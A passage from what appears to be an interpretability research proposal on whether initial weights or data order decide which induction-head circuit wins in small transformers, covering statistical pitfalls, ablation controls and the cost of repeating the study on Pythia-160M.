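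A further 20 runs per dataset could use batches 64 times as large, which cuts the typical gradient noise to an eighth. If the circuits still formed at about the same time as in the other runs, they wouldn't need noise to form, even if it sometimes determined which one became dominant.

### How the experiment could mislead

The experiment has 800 runs but only 20 sets of starting weights, so it is less precise than the number of runs makes it look. If the effects of the starting weights follow a bell curve, the 95% interval around the hypothetical 55% is about 41% to 73%. With only three sets, it would be 23% to 98%, even with 20 data orders.

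Some published grids have only 15 runs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used five sets of starting weights and three data orders, and reported that both matter about equally for behaviour on unfamiliar data. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) used three sets of starting weights and five data orders. Grids of this size can show that seeds matter, but not how much each factor contributes.

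The choice of seeds can also bias the result. Yang and Park compared the effects of the original training seed and the fine-tuning seed. The original seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance among seven seeds chosen to include very good and very bad ones, but 73.6% among 43 seeds chosen at random. The experiment should therefore use the first 20 starts drawn, without replacing any whose run looks odd.

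The score that predicts winners could look accurate only because it was chosen after the results were known. If the circuits win equally often, a useless score has about a 4% chance of predicting the winner correctly for at least 11 of the 20 starts. An experimenter who tried 20 such scores, unrelated to each other, would have a 54% chance of finding at least one that did this well. Training another 200 starts with one data order each, and testing the chosen score only on those, would help.

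Backup circuits could make the winning circuit hard to identify. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 shares a first-layer head with the circuit in layers 1 and 3, so if the experimenter removes one, the other may take over. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes the same problem with single heads. The experimenter can avoid it by keeping only one circuit at a time, but cutting the other connections may also damage something that circuit relies on.

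Random cuts of the same size provide a comparison, but one random choice isn't enough because the result can vary widely with the seed. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a control that removed randomly chosen heads from a language model scored 36% with one seed. Eight other seeds averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%.

The results might also apply only to this task. The network has one head per layer, so it has few lottery tickets, and its starting weights may matter more than they would with eight heads per layer. The first step is worth 0.69 nats here and could be worth much more with a larger vocabulary. Repeating the experiment with two heads per layer and with a second task, such as Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains, would show how far the results extend.

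### Repeating it on a larger model

The small experiment is cheap. If each run takes three minutes on one graphics processor, which is a guess, all 800 take 40 hours.

Training a language model such as Pythia-160M would take more compute, but the runs wouldn't need its full 143,000 steps. Induction heads form at around step 1,200, so runs could stop at step 3,000. They would need to keep the full run's learning-rate schedule and use the same version of the training software, because Tang and colleagues found that two versions of the Pythia software used different schedules.

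Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, and each step processes about 2.1 million tokens. On an A100 processor working at 40% of its maximum speed, a run of 3,000 steps would take about 13 hours. Pairing each of ten sets of starting weights with each of ten data orders gives 100 runs, which would take about 1,300 processor-hours, or roughly $2,700 at an assumed $2 per hour. Training all 100 models to the end would take about 64,000 processor-hours.

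The larger experiment would need a different definition of the winner. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 9,504 possible pairs of heads in different layers, and several induction heads usually form. The experimenter could compare which five heads are the strongest induction heads in each run. Two random sets of five of the 144 heads would share 0.17 heads on average, so an overlap of even two or three would be strong evidence that the starting weights matter.

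The stepwise explanation would be much harder to test there. In ordinary text, copying from the context and knowing the previous token are both useful early on, and no simple change to the text removes those uses without changing much else. An experimenter could instead block one of the parts during training, but this might push the model towards a circuit it wouldn't otherwise learn.
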